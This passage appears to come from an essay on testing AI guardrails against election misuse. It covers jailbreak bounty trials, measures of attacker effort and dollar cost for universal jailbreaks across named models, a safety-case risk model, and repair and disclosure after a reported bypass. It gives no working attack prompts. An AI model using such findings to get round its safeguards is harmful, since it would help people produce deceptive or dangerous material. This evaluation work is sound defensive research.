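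The demo differed from real misuse in ways that helped the participants. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

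The grader would be less of an advantage for election misuse, because anyone can read a fake comment and see at once whether it is usable.

The grader, a language model, made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. Although this rate is small, a few grades can change the result of a trial in which only four people succeed, so Anthropic regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short.

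### Choosing what to measure

The simplest measure is the success rate per attempt. In the tests of the successor system, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. But careless attempts lower this rate without any change to the guardrail. Another 198,000 hopeless requests would have halved it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on that system, partly addresses this problem by counting only requests from users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, which leaves out people who were using their free access for something else.

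The effort an attacker needs to succeed for the first time is a harder measure to dilute. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's. Both systems failed, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown the roughly fortyfold increase in time.

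Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, measure an attacker's effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

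These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. According to FAR.AI, an attacker who could learn from the results would find far more ways past the safeguards, about ten times as many for some models. The prices also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's trials, because FAR.AI counted a method as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain, while Anthropic required it to work on all of them.

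An owner also needs to measure how useful the jailbroken answers are, because some jailbreaks make a model much less capable, and an attacker who uses one may get a wrong answer. When Anthropic tried several jailbreaks on a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% with some of them, but fell less with others.

In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It considers how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero, regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a severe software flaw in 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would have rated highly then but would rate zero today, because every scanner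 now detects that flaw.

On such a scale, nearly every election jailbreak would rate zero, because a small open model or a person can also write persuasive comments. The draft scale is reasonable for its purpose, but an election owner should measure how much work the guardrail adds. One way is to compare how many usable comments a tester gets per hour from the guarded system with how many the same tester can produce per hour using an open model.

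Finally, the owner should measure how long it takes to detect and repair a failure. Suppose a successful method produces 100 usable comments an hour, day and night. If one guardrail takes 23 hours to defeat but its owner needs five days to notice and fix the problem, the attacker gets 12,000 comments. If another takes 5 hours to defeat but its owner notices and fixes the problem in an hour, the attacker gets 100. Anthropic froze its classifiers during its demo, so the demo provides no evidence about detection and repair times.

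### From effort to risk

The owner of a guardrail that takes 23 hours to defeat still has to decide whether that is long enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues set a limit on expected harm in their safety case and use the test results to argue that the product stays below it. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, explains that such a threshold lets a developer use its measurements to make release decisions.

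Their model estimates the expected annual harm *R* in a given situation as:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* is the average damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after spending time *t*. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) because people must spend part of their time getting past them. The harm due to the product is *R* with the guarded product minus *R* without any AI assistant.

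In a simplified election example, a campaign of fake comments takes 60 hours by hand and 20 hours with an unguarded chatbot. It always succeeds if the operator puts in the time. Of 100 people tempted to run such a campaign, some would give up if it took too long. Once someone gets past the guardrail, the same method works for the rest of the campaign.

| What the operator uses | Hours needed | Campaigns that go ahead | Campaigns due to the chatbot |
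|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Chatbot with guardrail B | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Chatbot with guardrail B and suspensions | 43 | 20 | 10 |

The guard model alone prevents a quarter of the campaigns due to the chatbot, and adding suspensions prevents three-quarters. But suppose an open model could do the same job in 30 hours, and 35 of the 100 people would put in that much time. Operators would switch to it rather than spend 43 hours using the chatbot. The chatbot with suspensions would then add no campaigns, but 35 would still take place. The owner would have a good safety case for the product even though voters would see only a modest improvement.

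Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn that very cautious assumptions could lead to false alarms. The uncertainty is worse for elections, because experts can try to estimate the deaths from a chemical attack, but nobody has a good estimate of *D* for a thousand fake comments, many of which no one reads.

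### Repairs and retests

A guardrail that passes before release can fail later, as more people try to defeat it and share what works. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers continue for as long as the product is available. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month, a period they chose arbitrarily, to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, risk took about three months to exceed the limit after the discovery of a universal jailbreak, because each attacker still had a long project to complete.

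Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repaired the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to have the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July.

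Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. Anthropic also disputes that the original problem was serious, because it found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

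The 99% figure is a fixed-prompt score, because it concerns one known method. A proper retest would give testers a fresh budget to find variations on that method, and would measure whether their first success took more effort than before. It would also repeat the false positive test, because a developer can easily fix one failure by blocking a whole subject, and blocking elections would deny answers to many honest users.

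Owners should also retest a guardrail after relaxing it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false positives. The change may have been sensible, but test results from before August don't establish how well the looser version works.

### Why elections are harder to test

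Companies have put much of their safeguard effort into biology, and the AI Security Institute found that safeguards in other areas were often much easier to defeat. The institute suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because blocking too much does less damage there. Political writing has many harmless uses, so it is risky to assume that an election guardrail will hold up as well as Anthropic's classifiers did.

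Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as success. They can easily confirm that a deadline is false, but it is much harder to agree on whether a satirical speech misrepresents a candidate or whether ten comments sound like ten different people. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 40 drafts that all three reviewers consider violations and another 60 on which they split. The success rate is between 4% and 10%, depending on how the owner counts the disputed drafts. The owner should set that rule before the test begins, publish both figures, and choose reviewers with different political views.

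Nobody can ethically test the final step, which is whether the material influences voters. Persuasion experiments have used participants who had consented and whom researchers could debrief. Releasing 200 fake residents into a real campaign to see whether anyone's vote changes would deceive people who had not consented, and might affect the result. Testers can instead use an invented election with paid participants, or count the usable drafts and delete them. Both are acceptable substitutes, but they measure access to deceptive material rather than its effect on an election.

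The one-month repair period also makes sense only if harm takes weeks to prepare. A false claim about polling hours can cause harm in an afternoon, and the false video about James Talarico appeared during early voting. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply where harm can come quickly or by many routes, and both are true of elections.

Operators change their methods during a campaign, and the subject matter changes too. A candidate may withdraw, or a court may move a deadline. A test completed in August can't include an October scandal. An owner could run a full test before the campaign and then a small one every week, giving a few testers several hours and the latest news. The weekly tests would miss rarer weaknesses but would probably reveal a sudden drop in the effort needed to get past the guardrail.

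The owner should also decide in advance what to switch off if a repair takes too long. Clymer and colleagues' last resort is to restrict access to the whole assistant. On election day, that would cut voters off from its polling information, so a narrower response makes more sense. For example, the owner could suspend bulk political writing but let the assistant keep answering questions about how to vote.

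### What to publish, and who should check

Publishing test results lets outsiders compare products and puts pressure on the makers of weak ones, but it can also help attackers. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks, but its ranking still shows anyone planning misuse which products to try first. Withholding the ranking might not have protected the weak products for long, though, because the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks were already on public forums and in code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

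Anthropic is more restrictive with the testers in its bug bounty programme. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. They also need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. This secrecy is easy to defend while a weakness remains unfixed and harder to justify afterwards, though a description of an old method might help someone find a new one. It also prevents testers from publicly correcting the company's account of how serious a problem was.

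The AI Security Institute recommends that developers show their full justification to relevant outside parties and publish a version with sensitive details removed. For an election guardrail, the public version could safely include the stated threat, the testers' skills and budget, the criteria for success, the effort needed for the first success, the false positive rate and the time taken to repair each failure, since none of these would show an attacker how to get past the guardrail. The attack methods that worked and the exact test requests should stay private, at least until after the vote.

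The timing of disclosure matters more for elections than for most subjects. If testers find a serious weakness five days before the vote, publishing it may invite misuse that the owner has no time to stop, but staying silent leaves voters trusting a product the owner knows is unreliable. The best compromise seems to be a warning that describes the kind of answer affected without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

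Outside assessors have less reason than the company to want a good result, but what they can find out depends on their access. An assessor who has only the public product can measure how much effort it takes to get past the guardrail for the first time. The assessor needs the company's internal records to learn which safeguard stopped an attempt, how often the guardrail blocks honest users, or how soon staff noticed an attack. Those records contain trade secrets and users' political conversations, so the company has legitimate reasons to remove some material from a published assessment, but it also has a motive to remove embarrassing findings.

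A fair arrangement would let the company remove working methods of evading the guardrail and personal data from the published report, but not results. The assessors should choose what to test, and should be free to say publicly that the company removed something and whether the missing material would change their conclusion. Without that statement, readers can't tell a harmless redaction from one that hides a failure.

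Government bodies have tested safeguards against weapons and hacking misuse with apparent success, and they can handle secret material. They are less suited to testing election guardrails, because an agency that reports to the governing party would be judging which political messages a chatbot should block, and would learn how to get past the guardrail before anyone else did. Owners of election guardrails would do better to use several assessors, including groups that opposing parties trust, and give them all the same access.
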